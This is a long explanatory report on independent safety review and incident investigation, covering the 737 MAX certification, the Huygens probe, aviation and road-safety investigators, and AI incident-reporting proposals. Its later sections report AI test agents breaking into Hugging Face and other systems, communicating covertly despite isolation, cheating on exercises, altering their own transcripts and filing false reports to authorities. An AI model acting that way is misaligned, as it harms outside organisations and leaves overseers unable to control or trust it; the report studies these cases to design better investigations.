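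Boeing originally designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed, where the aircraft might otherwise have broken the rules on handling. It could tilt the stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, by at most 0.6 degrees. During test flights in 2016 the aircraft also behaved unacceptably near a stall at low speed, so Boeing extended MCAS to cover that. Because the stabiliser has less effect at low speed, Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, as The Seattle Times reported after the second crash.

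MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, so one full command now lasted about nine seconds instead of two. MCAS could start again after a pilot corrected it. In its own later review, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA, 2022) lists the size and repetition of the commands, and the reliance on a single sensor, among the safety issues it had to resolve.

That sensor measured the *angle of attack*, the angle at which the wing meets the air. After the crashes, the FAA convened an international panel, the Joint Authorities Technical Review. Its report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), points out that MCAS had no sensor voting, in which a computer compares several sensors and ignores one that disagrees with the rest.

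The panel also explains how such a basic weakness passed review. When a manufacturer modifies an existing aircraft, the rules focus the review on each change and the areas it affects. MCAS depended on the angle-of-attack sensors, but Boeing had not changed them and MCAS did not affect them, so they fell outside that focus. Panel members recommended that the rules also cover "areas affecting a change." Anyone reviewing a software update to a robot can likewise check which existing parts the new function depends on.

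The panel's observations show how a calculation can look satisfactory but prove little. Boeing had to show that a certain hazardous failure of MCAS was rarer than 1 in 10 million. It multiplied the probability of the failure by 1 in 1,000, the probability of the aircraft being in a particular part of its flight range, so a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 was enough. The panel thought this factor was meant for choosing test flights, not for this calculation.

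Boeing also estimated how far out of position the stabiliser could get before a pilot reacted. It assumed three seconds of movement at 0.2 degrees per second, or 0.6 degrees, and showed that the aircraft was still controllable. At the speed MCAS used, the stabiliser moves 0.81 degrees in three seconds, and a full MCAS command moves it four times the 0.6 degrees Boeing tested.

### What reached the regulator

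Boeing had presented MCAS as a modification of an existing system and said it would rarely activate, so the FAA concentrated on the engines and other items it considered riskier, according to AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020). When Boeing made MCAS more powerful in 2016, it did not send the FAA documents describing the change. The Los Angeles Times' *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds* (2020) adds that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change but key certification engineers did not.

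The Joint Authorities Technical Review found the same gap in the paperwork. Boeing had not updated its certification plans to cover the low-speed version of MCAS, and its description of the system was scattered over several documents. Even FAA staff who read everything they received would not have learned which signals MCAS used or how far it could move the stabiliser. An early draft of the pilots' operating manual covered MCAS but the final one left it out, so the FAA group that assessed pilot training wasn't fully aware of it either.

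Boeing's own employees did much of the checking. US law lets the FAA authorise a manufacturer's employees to approve work on its behalf, and most aviation authorities do something similar. The FAA at first delegated about 40% of the certification plans to Boeing, and more as the project went on. It initially kept the safety documents related to MCAS, but later delegated those too. Boeing had about 1,500 people in this role. The FAA office that supervised them had 45 people, including 24 engineers, to cover every Boeing airliner.

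The panel wrote that, with enough supervision, the amount of delegated work doesn't in itself compromise safety. However, it believed that direct FAA involvement in certifying MCAS would probably have led to a safer design. That is plausible but not certain, because some of the FAA's engineers had little experience of the relevant technology. *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, an audit by the Department of Transportation's inspector general, found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

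The same audit found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process. An aircraft can therefore be unsafe even when a review of compliance is complete and correct. Readers of any review should check whether the reviewers were asked to judge compliance or safety.

### A fault found before it could do harm

Boris Smeds, a radio engineer at the European Space Agency, caught a comparable fault in time. The agency's Huygens probe was to parachute onto Titan, Saturn's largest moon, in 2005. Radio signals take more than an hour to reach Earth from there, so the probe had to manage the descent alone and send its data to the Cassini spacecraft passing overhead. *Titan Calling*, James Oberg's 2004 article in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, describes the case.

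Cassini would be moving fast relative to the Huygens probe, so the probe's signal would reach it at a shifted frequency and the bits would arrive at a slightly different rate. The Italian company Alenia Spazio had designed a receiver that could handle the shifted frequency but not the changed bit rate. NASA's reviewers had not seen the specifications, which Alenia treated as commercially confidential, and NASA did not press for them. Before launch, managers had also turned down a full test of the radio link because engineers would have had to take flight hardware apart.

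In February 2000, more than two years after launch, Smeds used an antenna in California to send Cassini a realistic imitation of the probe's signal. A simpler test was already planned, and he had to argue for including the effects of motion on the signal. With those effects included, the receiver lost much of the data, a problem the simpler test would not have revealed.

Nobody could repair the receiver by then, so engineers changed Cassini's route to reduce the relative motion. Huygens landed in January 2005 and sent back its measurements. But Cassini's instructions omitted a command to switch on part of the receiver for one of the two radio channels. Nobody noticed this despite years of extra attention to that radio link, and about half the pictures were lost.

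Smeds worked for the agency that owned the probe, but he had not built the receiver and did not answer to Alenia. He succeeded more because of a realistic test and his persistence than because of formal independence.

The 737 MAX is a second example. In June 2019, while the aircraft was grounded, FAA pilots in a simulator found that a fault in a flight-control computer could also push the nose down, and that recovery could take too long. Boeing redesigned the software so that the aircraft's two flight-control computers check each other. This time the FAA did the testing itself and could keep the aircraft grounded. But its independence was still disputed. Senate Commerce Committee staff later concluded that Boeing had inappropriately influenced other simulator tests, which measured how quickly pilots react when MCAS fails.

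### Why successes are hard to count

Suppose 100 new systems go through review, ten of them have a flaw that would kill someone, and the reviewers catch eight. The public later hears of two fatal accidents, and inquiries into both find that reviewers missed the flaw. The developers of the other eight systems changed their designs before launch and had no reason to publicise it. Someone who studies only the accidents will conclude that reviewers fail every time. The accidents would look the same if only two systems had been dangerous and the reviewers had missed both.

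Nimrod and the 737 MAX are well documented because people died. We can learn from them how reviews fail, but we can't use them to estimate how often this happens. It is also impossible to prove that a particular flaw would have caused an accident if it hadn't been repaired. Huygens is unusual because engineers could observe the data loss without losing the probe.

A commissioner can collect better evidence with little extra work. For every finding, the reviewers should write down how serious they think it is before anyone knows what a repair will cost. The developer should then record what it changed and whether a test reproduced the fault. After a few dozen reviews, these records would show roughly how often a review leads to an important change.

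### What the failed reviews had in common

Timing was a problem in all of these cases. Boeing's hazard analysis of MCAS reached the FAA when official test flights were about to start, which the panel considered much too late for the FAA to influence the design. On the Huygens mission, a small change to the receiver's settings before launch would have solved the problem. People also resist late findings more, because they have more to lose by accepting them. It helps to compare the date of each finding with the date after which the developer could no longer change that part of the design.

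Reviewers also worked from partial information. NASA never saw the receiver's specifications, and the FAA received only a summary of the hazard analysis. QinetiQ could have read BAE's reports but didn't. A reader should therefore ask the reviewers what they requested and did not get, and then ask about a detail deep in the safety case to check that they read it.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review did well to state that export controls and the secrecy rules of accident investigations had limited its access, and that it could not judge maintenance because it lacked the expertise. It also let its members submit recommendations that the others did not support. A report that admits such limits deserves more trust than one that does not, though it may look weaker.

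Financial interests weakened the reviews in ways less obvious than bribery. BAE was examining an aircraft from its own corporate family. Boeing was competing with Airbus's new A320neo, and the House inquiry listed production pressure and "conflicted representation" among its main themes, as JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) reports. Boeing paid the employees who approved work for the FAA. The panel saw signs of undue pressure on them, and Boeing's procedures required them to try to resolve problems internally before taking them to the FAA's experts. The House inquiry found that Boeing had dismissed or inadequately addressed internal safety concerns about MCAS, according to AirInsight (2020). A regulator who saw only the final documents would not have known that anyone had objected.

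A correct finding is useless if nobody has to act on it. In 1993 Boscombe Down, Britain's military aircraft test centre, advised against releasing the Chinook Mk2 helicopter to service because nobody could verify the software that controlled its engines. The advice changed very little, and the RAF put the helicopter into service anyway. One crashed in Scotland in June 1994, killing all 29 people aboard. Investigators never established the cause, so the crash does not prove the testers right.

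After the Nimrod review, Britain's armed forces made named senior officers, called duty holders, responsible for accepting or refusing risks to life, so a specific person is responsible for each finding. Spayne, Lacey and colleagues argue in *Autonomy is the answer, what was the question again?* that this arrangement works poorly for autonomous systems. One authority certifies that the equipment is safe to operate, and another trains people to operate it safely. If an AI takes over the operator's judgement, neither authority has the expertise to examine what the AI learned from its training data.

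Expert panels also have trouble getting their recommendations carried out. The FAA agreed to all 14 recommendations from the inspector general's audit, but two were still open in mid-2026. One of those was to update the modified-aircraft rule, which had not required anyone to ask what MCAS depended on.

### Delay and false security

Some engineers argue that independent review does more harm than good, because it delays useful systems and reassures people who ought to stay worried. Their best evidence is the safety case for the Nimrod aircraft, which took four years and cost several hundred thousand pounds. Haddon-Cave says that such documents had become "positively dangerous" because they lulled people into a false sense of security. Three organisations were involved in the Nimrod handover, and each could assume that another had read the safety case carefully. A clean result can also mislead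 people about newer systems, as when Anthropic's pre-release tests gave no warning of its models' break-ins at outside organisations in 2026.

Haddon-Cave cites Lord Cullen's inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash in London, which heard complaints about railway safety cases much like those about the Nimrod's. One former inspector told the inquiry that auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

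Haddon-Cave calls safety cases invaluable and wanted Britain to keep them. He wanted them to be shorter, written in-house with the people who fly and maintain the aircraft, and renamed "risk cases" so that nobody would start by assuming safety. He objected to paying outsiders to write the argument. He also made independence one of his four principles for the new system. This is broadly compatible with writing safety cases in-house, since people who know a machine can write its safety case and others can then challenge it.

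Delay can do real harm, including deaths. Based on the crash rates reported for Waymo's robotaxis, people driving themselves would have about 2.8 more crashes per million miles, so holding back a taxi that safe for three months would hurt people. But nobody knows before launch whether a taxi is that safe, and a developer that could show it quickly would have little to fear from a review.

The FAA grounded the 737 MAX for 20 months, which cost Boeing around $20 billion. Leaving the deaths aside, reviews costing $100 million each, including the delay, would pay for themselves if one in every 200 prevented a loss of that size. Whether reviewers achieve that rate is unknown, because prevented losses are hard to count. A firm with forty delivery robots could not afford even a hundredth of the cost of such a review. Its town might reasonably accept a two-week review by two outside engineers, provided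 that they see the final software and that the robots stay in the depot until someone has measured how they perform at dusk.

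## Deciding who investigates and with what powers

Suppose the delivery robots pass their review and start work, and one later rolls off the kerb in front of a van. The driver brakes hard and stops a metre short, and the company promises to look into it. The council that issued the robots' permit has to decide whether the company's own investigation is enough or somebody else should investigate.

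### Which incidents deserve an investigation

An incident can warrant investigation even if nobody is hurt. The van driver prevented the collision, so the lack of an injury is not evidence that the robot acted safely. In aviation, Annex 13, the international rules for air accidents, requires an investigation of accidents and, for aircraft above 2,250 kilograms, of *serious incidents*, in which an accident was highly probable.

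An event also deserves attention if it contradicts the safety case. The company claimed that the robot does not set off when a vehicle is less than eight seconds away. The van was much closer, so either the claim is false or the robot got into the road in a way the company had not considered. Events that nobody can explain should rank above events with an obvious cause, and a fault in software that all forty robots run matters more than a loose wheel on one.

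Before it starts operating, an operator should write down which events will trigger an investigation, because it will later have reasons to call any event minor. METR, which reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, wants AI developers to log misbehaviour by their agents systematically and investigate the worst cases in depth, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. In May 2026 METR described 44 incidents in which agents from the major developers had acted against their users' intentions, for example by breaking out of a test environment or faking results.

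### Four possible investigators

| Investigator | How it gets evidence | What it can do with its findings | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The operator | It already has the logs and the engineers | Change the system the same day | It judges its own work and chooses what to publish |
| Outsiders the operator invites | The operator agrees to share it | Publish within the agreed terms | The operator sets the scope and need not invite them again |
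| A regulator | Legal demands for documents and data | Order repairs, impose fines or withdraw permission | It may have approved the system itself |
| A separate safety board | Subpoenas, which are legal orders to hand over evidence or testify | Publish the causes and recommend changes | It cannot order anyone to act on them |

Operators should nearly always start their own inquiry, because nobody else can stop the fleet within the hour. But they can be slow to notice that there is anything to investigate. In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The Decoder reports that at least a week passed after the first misbehaviour before OpenAI realised its own models were responsible, and by then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. Hugging Face did its own forensic analysis and counted about 17,600 automated actions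 over two and a half days. A victim can learn a lot from its own records, but it cannot see from them why the agents acted as they did.

The council in the robot case has more leverage than Hugging Face had, because the company needs its permit. The council can make the permit conditional on the company reporting certain events within a day, keeping the logs, paying for an investigator the council picks, and letting that investigator publish. If a town asks for such conditions before the robots start work, it can get the company to agree to much of what a national board can require by law.

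### How aviation investigates

Under Annex 13, the country where an aircraft crashes normally runs the investigation. The countries where the aircraft was registered, designed and built, and where its operator is based, may each send a representative, who can bring advisers from the airline or the manufacturer. Uniting Aviation's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13* explains that a country with a special interest, such as one whose citizens died, can also appoint an expert. That expert may visit the scene, see the factual information that the investigating country releases, and receive the final report.

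This brings the people who understand the machine into the investigation without putting them in charge of it. A government embarrassed by the findings also cannot easily hide them, because several other governments know the facts. The arrangement works less well when the country in charge is under suspicion. ATC News' *ICAO strengthens global framework for accident investigations, addresses conflicts of interest* reports that ICAO, the UN agency responsible for Annex 13, decided to strengthen its rules on independence after several airliner crashes that missiles or other attacks may have caused. A country can also let another country's investigators take over, as Ukraine did when it let the Dutch Safety Board lead the investigation into Malaysia Airlines flight MH17, which a missile destroyed above Ukraine in 2014.

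In the United States, the NTSB investigates transport accidents. The president appoints its five members for five-year terms with the Senate's consent, and no more than three may belong to one party. The board began in 1967 with ties to the Department of Transportation. Congress cut those ties in the 1970s, reasoning that investigators often have to criticise the department's rules and inspectors. The FAA, which approved the 737 MAX, is part of that department.

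The NTSB can subpoena witnesses and records, enter property, and take parts away for testing. It also relies on a party system, in which the investigator in charge invites organisations with useful technical knowledge, such as the manufacturer, the airline and the pilots' union, to supply specialists. They work in groups under NTSB staff and help to establish the facts. Lawyers and insurers may not take part. The parties can propose findings, but the board's staff write the analysis, and its members vote on the *probable cause*, the formal statement of what led to the accident.

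The board needs the parties because it has only a few hundred employees and cannot have an expert on every engine and flight computer. But a manufacturer's engineers learn the facts early while their employer prepares for lawsuits, and they may steer a working group towards explanations that cost the company less. RAND researchers warned about this conflict in *Safety in the Skies*, a study of the NTSB from around 2000. The board can expel a party that breaks the rules. In 2018 it removed Tesla from the investigation of a fatal crash in Mountain View, California, for publishing information about the crash before the board had checked it. Tesla said it had already decided to withdraw.

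The board gets much of its influence from publishing its work. It releases a file of factual evidence along with its report, so outsiders can check whether the evidence supports the report. Annex 13 restricts the release of witness statements and cockpit voice recordings, because pilots would say less if they expected their words to be broadcast. Litigants in a damages suit can use the facts that the staff collect but not the board's report, which the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) defines as the document containing the probable cause. A family suing an airline can therefore use the staff's facts to show a jury how fast the aircraft was descending, but must find its own expert to explain why.

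### Recalls, and inspectors who have yet to start

The NTSB routinely investigates civil aviation accidents but chooses to investigate very few road crashes. Robotaxi companies therefore deal more often with NHTSA, the national road safety regulator. NHTSA can demand documents, and since 2021 it has ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving. If it finds a defect that creates an unreasonable risk, it can order a recall. It seldom needs to, because most companies recall their vehicles once an order looks likely.

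In October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise. The robotaxi struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. The following month, Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change their software. Its first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging, and in 2024 the company agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty.

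The NTSB could not have imposed either the recall or the penalty. But NHTSA has to establish that a vehicle is defective, so it focuses on the vehicle. A safety board can also investigate why the company's managers sent an incomplete report and whether NHTSA's own reporting rules were clear, and it can publish findings that criticize NHTSA. The two work best together, with the regulator getting the fleet fixed promptly and the board explaining the crash a year later.

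Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a similar division. It provides for statutory inspectors who will investigate incidents involving authorised self-driving vehicles, much as separate branches already investigate air, sea and rail accidents. They will be able to demand information and seize evidence, and their job is to identify and reduce risks, not to establish blame. Another part of the Act lets regulators impose penalties and suspend or withdraw a vehicle's authorisation.

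The government is bringing the Act into force in stages and has planned to complete the regime in the second half of 2027. It brought forward permits for taxi and bus trials without a safety driver to spring 2026. On that timetable, the public could be riding in driverless taxis more than a year before the inspectors' regime is complete. Until then, the police would investigate serious crashes to look for offences.

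### Six days at OpenAI

None of these bodies had a duty to investigate the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI investigated it and invited outsiders to examine part of it. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe what they found and the terms they worked under. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR. Ryan Greenblatt, whom METR hired for the job, works for Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control.

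The three spent six days on OpenAI's premises. They agreed to two days at the end of July, and OpenAI then invited them back for two more visits in August. METR took no payment, as usual, but the team used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models to analyse the data.

OpenAI set the period to be investigated, 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. Investigators were to establish which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and whether they worked together. OpenAI added the seventh question, whether the test itself had contributed.

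The investigators agreed not to examine the earlier incidents during training, the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, the safeguards, the full extent of the security breach, or OpenAI's investigation and planned repairs. They also did not examine how training had produced the behaviour.

They found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had found a way to communicate and had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them later took part in the attack. OpenAI had given the agents hacking exercises, some of which could not be solved as intended, and the agents given those exercises looked for ways to cheat. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Some also altered small parts of their own transcripts, the records of what each agent read, wrote and did.

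The report includes unusually helpful information for judging how far to trust its findings. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). One million tokens is about 750,000 words of English, which would take a person about fifty hours to read. Three people working ten hours a day for six days have 180 hours in total, or about eight minutes per transcript.

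The investigators therefore had AI agents do most of the reading. These agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis and made errors that the investigators did not notice for some time. One missed a large amount of data while making a chart. The agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading, and so to describe its deceptions too kindly.

GPT-5.6 Sol, the model Wijk and colleagues used to read the transcripts, was one of the two models behind the attack and accounted for about 5% of the agents involved. The researchers saw no sign that it had lied to them, but wrote that they could not rule this out. An aviation board would not ask a pilot's colleagues to summarise the cockpit recording. Using an AI would have been hard to avoid here, because only an AI could have read so much so quickly, but an investigator could at least have had another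 company's model read a sample of the same transcripts. OpenAI would have had to agree, since the transcripts contain its confidential information.

The investigators could not run the other model, an unreleased one that made up about 95% of the agents. OpenAI had shut it down and encrypted it, and said its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators therefore could not put the model back in the same situation with one thing changed, which is the most direct way to find out why it behaved as it did.

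OpenAI could redact anything that was not already public, except the general scope and terms of the work. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty, down from more than a hundred in the private version, and removed some background on how the main model was trained and used. According to the report, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions.

### Was it worth doing on those terms?

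Wijk and colleagues defend the decision to start early because OpenAI was still working out what had happened and its researchers were available to answer questions and find the data the outsiders asked for. Later events support them. On the first two visits they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion, a method that over-represents attackers. After they pointed out the gap in a private draft, OpenAI supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts chosen by a broader rule. They tested the new set by picking 100 messages at random and checking whether it included the agents that had written them. They concluded that the agents in the set were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the main message board, but that the transcripts, most of which had small gaps, recorded only a bit over 90% of it.

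Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026) quotes Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, objecting that six days of supervised access for "hand-picked investigators" was no substitute for public release. He added that the investigators themselves could not rule out errors in their AI-assisted analysis. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened an inquiry in September. He complained that the investigators had been unable to query the main model and that OpenAI had redacted important details about it, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026).

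Those facts are right, and the report discloses them. The report's scope is a more serious problem than its redactions. Hawley accused OpenAI of letting the tests continue when it knew its agents were misbehaving. Wijk and colleagues' chronology covers part of this. After heavy agent activity caused an outage on 4 July, OpenAI started a security investigation, paused some tests and replaced the affected software. It approved a restart on 7 July, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face came from the tests that followed. But the chronology does not show what the people who approved the restart knew about the agents' behaviour or which warnings they received. A safety board would have started with the meeting where the restart was approved, which OpenAI's terms excluded from the report's scope.

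In reply to the senators, OpenAI said it had investigated extensively and published a detailed report on what happened and what it was changing, according to Boston 25 News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach*. METR's investigators did not see that report before publication and did not check its claims.

CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face hack by rogue AI agents* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's agents had also used a German-language wiki and more than ten other websites to communicate without permission. An investigation limited to seven questions about one attack could not have been expected to uncover that.

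METR had described a much more thorough investigation in a post dated 28 July, the day before it agreed terms with OpenAI. According to The Decoder's summary, METR wanted independent researchers to be able to run every model involved, see complete transcripts, interview staff, and search the training data for similar behaviour. They should also ask which parts of training encouraged the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause. METR thought this could take weeks or months, and that a narrower first investigation could give the public the basic facts sooner. The OpenAI investigation was of this narrower kind and did its job well, but nobody was obliged to commission the longer one.

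### What operators have to report

Outsiders cannot investigate an event that the operator does not disclose. In June 2026, OpenAI's agents breached a statistics portal used by the Australian agency that handles welfare payments. OpenAI learned of the breach in August, but Australia's prime minister said the company did not tell him until 10 September, when it sent its findings to a general government inbox (Johnson, 2026, *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*).

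California has required developers of the most advanced AI models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state since January 2026. They normally have 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But state officials said that the Hugging Face break-in did not meet the threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief. Most categories in the law's definition require a death, an injury or the start of a catastrophe. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it.

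The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. OpenAI notified the EU about Hugging Face. GovAI points out that the EU's rules do not require an independent investigation of an incident or make developers routinely share what they learned. The European Commission can evaluate a model itself and appoint experts to do so, but it is not required to.

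The US federal rule on reporting AI incidents is so far a demand from the White House. In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had, among other things, submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's website and reported a fictitious killing to the Philadelphia police. The department processed none of the applications. The White House's AI working group, the Super Intelligence Force, responded that every AI company must report such incidents immediately and repair the damage. Late reports "will not be tolerated", according to RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*. The group also expects companies to cooperate with law enforcement. But UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* notes that the reported statement does not specify how the government will monitor compliance or what sanctions it might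 impose.

A bill by Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, is more definite. It would give government-designated developers seven days from learning of an incident to report it, with penalties of up to $2 million per violation, according to PolicyRisk's *AI Incident Reporting Act*. One category of incident in the text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) covers behaviour that undermines people's control of a model. It excludes behaviour that appears only because an evaluation was designed to draw it out, if the model is not in production and would not act similarly in real use.

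OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation. The evaluation was meant to draw out hacking of practice targets, not of another company, so the exclusion probably would not apply. But a company that preferred not to report could argue that it does, and the seven days would pass while its lawyers considered the question.

GovAI's brief recommends rules that would close this gap. Reporting rules would cover near misses as well as incidents during training, testing and internal use, and sufficiently serious events would require independent investigation. The brief also recommends making it easier to establish whose agent did something, specifying which data developers must keep, trying out legal protection for early and candid reports, and requiring developers to plan repairs that somebody then checks. Under those rules, a regulator would have heard about the Hugging Face attack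 whether or not anyone was hurt, and OpenAI could not have set the limits of the investigation.

### Proposals for an investigation board

Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced a bill on 24 September 2026 to create a Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations, whose design closely follows the NTSB's. Johnson reports that the board would have five members with five-year terms, no more than three of them from one party, and would have its own technical staff and the power to subpoena witnesses. It could examine near misses and failures of government oversight but would not assign legal fault or liability. It would have to publish its findings and recommendations, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe*.

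A second bill, the ROOT CAUSE Act, followed on 18 November. It came from Republican Morgan Luttrell and Democrat Ritchie Torres, and would put a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board inside CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents* says that the board would have no power to regulate and that its reviews would not assign civil or criminal liability. ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* says that the board would publish its criteria for choosing cases and that each investigation would need approval from a majority of members.

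Choosing cases by majority vote is a weakness. The NTSB does not vote on whether to investigate an airliner crash, so nobody can lobby it to decline. A board that chooses its cases should still be required to investigate some, such as any break-in by an AI agent at an outside organisation. The board's location inside CISA also matters, because CISA advises companies and federal agencies on security and may have to explain that advice after an attack.

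The United States has already tried a weaker version, the Cyber Safety Review Board, which the Department of Homeland Security set up in 2022. Its part-time members kept their jobs in government and industry, whereas the NTSB's members are full-time. The Atlantic Council recommended a mix of full-time and part-time members and a public process for handling conflicts of interest. ExecutiveGov reports that the Trump administration abolished the board in January 2025. The department could do this with a memo because Congress had not created the board by statute. Either of the new bills would at least make such a board harder to abolish.

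Both proposals also cover only cyber incidents, so neither board would investigate a warehouse robot that crushed a worker, or an AI agent that paid a thousand forged invoices without breaking into anything. The Markey bill focuses on federal systems and critical infrastructure, and it isn't clear that Hugging Face would count. A broader board would need experts on far more kinds of system, but many questions about a learned component are the same for a robot and an AI agent.

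It is unclear whether either bill will pass. Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress in November 2026, and Markey has promised many subpoenas, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). But bills that have not passed when the new Congress meets in January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. In the meantime, congressional committees can subpoena companies themselves, but they are a poor substitute for a safety board because they have few engineers and strong reasons to look for someone to blame.

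### Secrets, lawsuits and silence

AI companies' need to protect secrets is a reason to limit what an investigator publishes, but not what an investigator sees. A full account of how OpenAI trained the model behind most of the attack could help its competitors, and a full account of the attack could help criminals. Aircraft manufacturers give the NTSB confidential designs, and US law restricts what the agency may do with them. Moran's bill would similarly shield incident reports from public disclosure while letting the government act on them. But other developers can't correct a mistake they aren't allowed to read about, so a board should at least publish the cause in general terms and say what it left out.

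Fear of lawsuits is harder to deal with. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that nobody is sure who is liable when an AI agent breaks into a computer system. Until that is settled, a company's lawyers will advise it to say as little as possible. By the start of August, fifteen Republican state attorneys general had already told OpenAI to preserve its records (Mack, 2026, *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*). In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, suggests protecting companies from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme, while penalizing negligent or deliberate misreporting.

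Such protection should cover a company's report of what went wrong but not its liability for the incident. Otherwise, victims could reasonably object that a company can escape paying by confessing quickly. The NTSB's rule keeps the board's conclusions out of a damages suit but leaves the facts available. Under a similar rule for AI, Hugging Face could use the agents' logs in a suit over the break-in, but not the reporting company's account of what it thought had gone wrong.

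Investigators who depend on invitations have the opposite worry, that a company won't invite them back after a harsh report. Wijk and colleagues at METR wrote that they knew they might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected judgement calls during drafting and redaction, though they stood by their conclusions. Their admission is a strong argument for compulsory powers, because an investigator with a subpoena doesn't have to consider whether the company will invite them back.

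When reporting is mandatory, people may report only what the rule requires. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, a study of nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries, considers both mandatory thresholds and voluntary channels, and both regulators and agencies that have no power to punish. A sensible system would require reports of serious incidents and let engineers report smaller near misses to a body that cannot fine their employer.

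When the reporting period starts also affects what companies disclose. If it started at the incident, a company that discovered in August a break-in from June would already be late and would have a reason to stay silent. Moran's bill starts it when the developer learns of the incident, which removes that reason but gives developers a reason not to look for incidents. A reporting duty therefore needs to come with a duty to monitor the agents, and with penalties for companies that could have found a break-in through an ordinary search of their own logs.

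## Preserving and collecting the evidence

Evidence is already disappearing while the robot that rolled in front of the van stands on the pavement. Its memory holds the last two hours of camera images, and new images are overwriting the oldest ones. The company plans to send all forty robots a software update at midnight. The remote operator finishes her shift at six and will discuss the event with colleagues as she leaves. An investigator who arrives on Monday may find a robot with different software, no images of the van, and a witness whose account has become more coherent since Friday.

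### The first hours

The company therefore needs a written plan that its staff can start without waiting for the investigator. The order matters:

1. Make people safe. Stop the robot, make sure it cannot start again by itself, and help anyone who is hurt. Stop the other robots too if they might do the same thing.
2. Freeze the versions. Cancel the update, and save the exact software, maps, settings and model files that the robot was using.
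3. Copy the logs from the robot, the operator's console and the company's servers.
4. Record the surroundings. Photograph the robot's position, the kerb, the road markings and the light, and ask nearby shops for camera footage before they delete it.
5. Interview people separately and in private, beginning with the operator and the van driver.
6. Keep a register of every item from the first copy onwards, with who collected it, when and where, and everyone who has held it since.

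Cutting the power can erase the robot's working memory, so the plan should explain how to disable the motors while leaving the computer running. With an AI agent, the equivalent mistake is to delete the compromised computer and build a clean one before anyone has copied the original.

Investigators need the model files as well as the source code, because the code alone will not reproduce what a learned component did. Even the right files may not be enough. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, an account of a workshop held by the US standards institute, reports that AI systems can give different outputs under similar conditions, which makes an incident hard to reproduce.

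The operator should give her account before anyone shows her the video, because afterwards she will have trouble separating what she remembers from what she watched.

For each file, the register should include a *hash*, a short string that a standard program calculates from the file's contents. Changing a single character produces a different hash, so anyone can check months later that a copy matches the one the technician made on Friday, though a match doesn't mean the file was accurate in the first place.

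### What a vehicle has to record

Investigators can only copy what the designers decided to record. For a car or a delivery robot, they need at least five kinds of data.

| Record | Question it helps to answer about the near miss |
| --- | --- |
| Sensor data, such as camera images and radar returns | Was the van visible from the kerb? |
| Object tracks, the software's running list of what is nearby and how it is moving | Did the software notice the van, and did it take it for a van? |
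| Planned paths | Did the software intend to enter the road? |
| Commands to the motors and brakes, and the wheel movements that followed | Did the robot drive off the kerb or roll off it? |
| Messages to and from the remote operator, with the pictures she received | Did she send an override, and what could she see? |

It is safer to store the tracks and paths as the software produced them than to save only the sensor data and rerun the software later to recreate them. Rerunning works only if the same version is still available and it behaves the same way twice.

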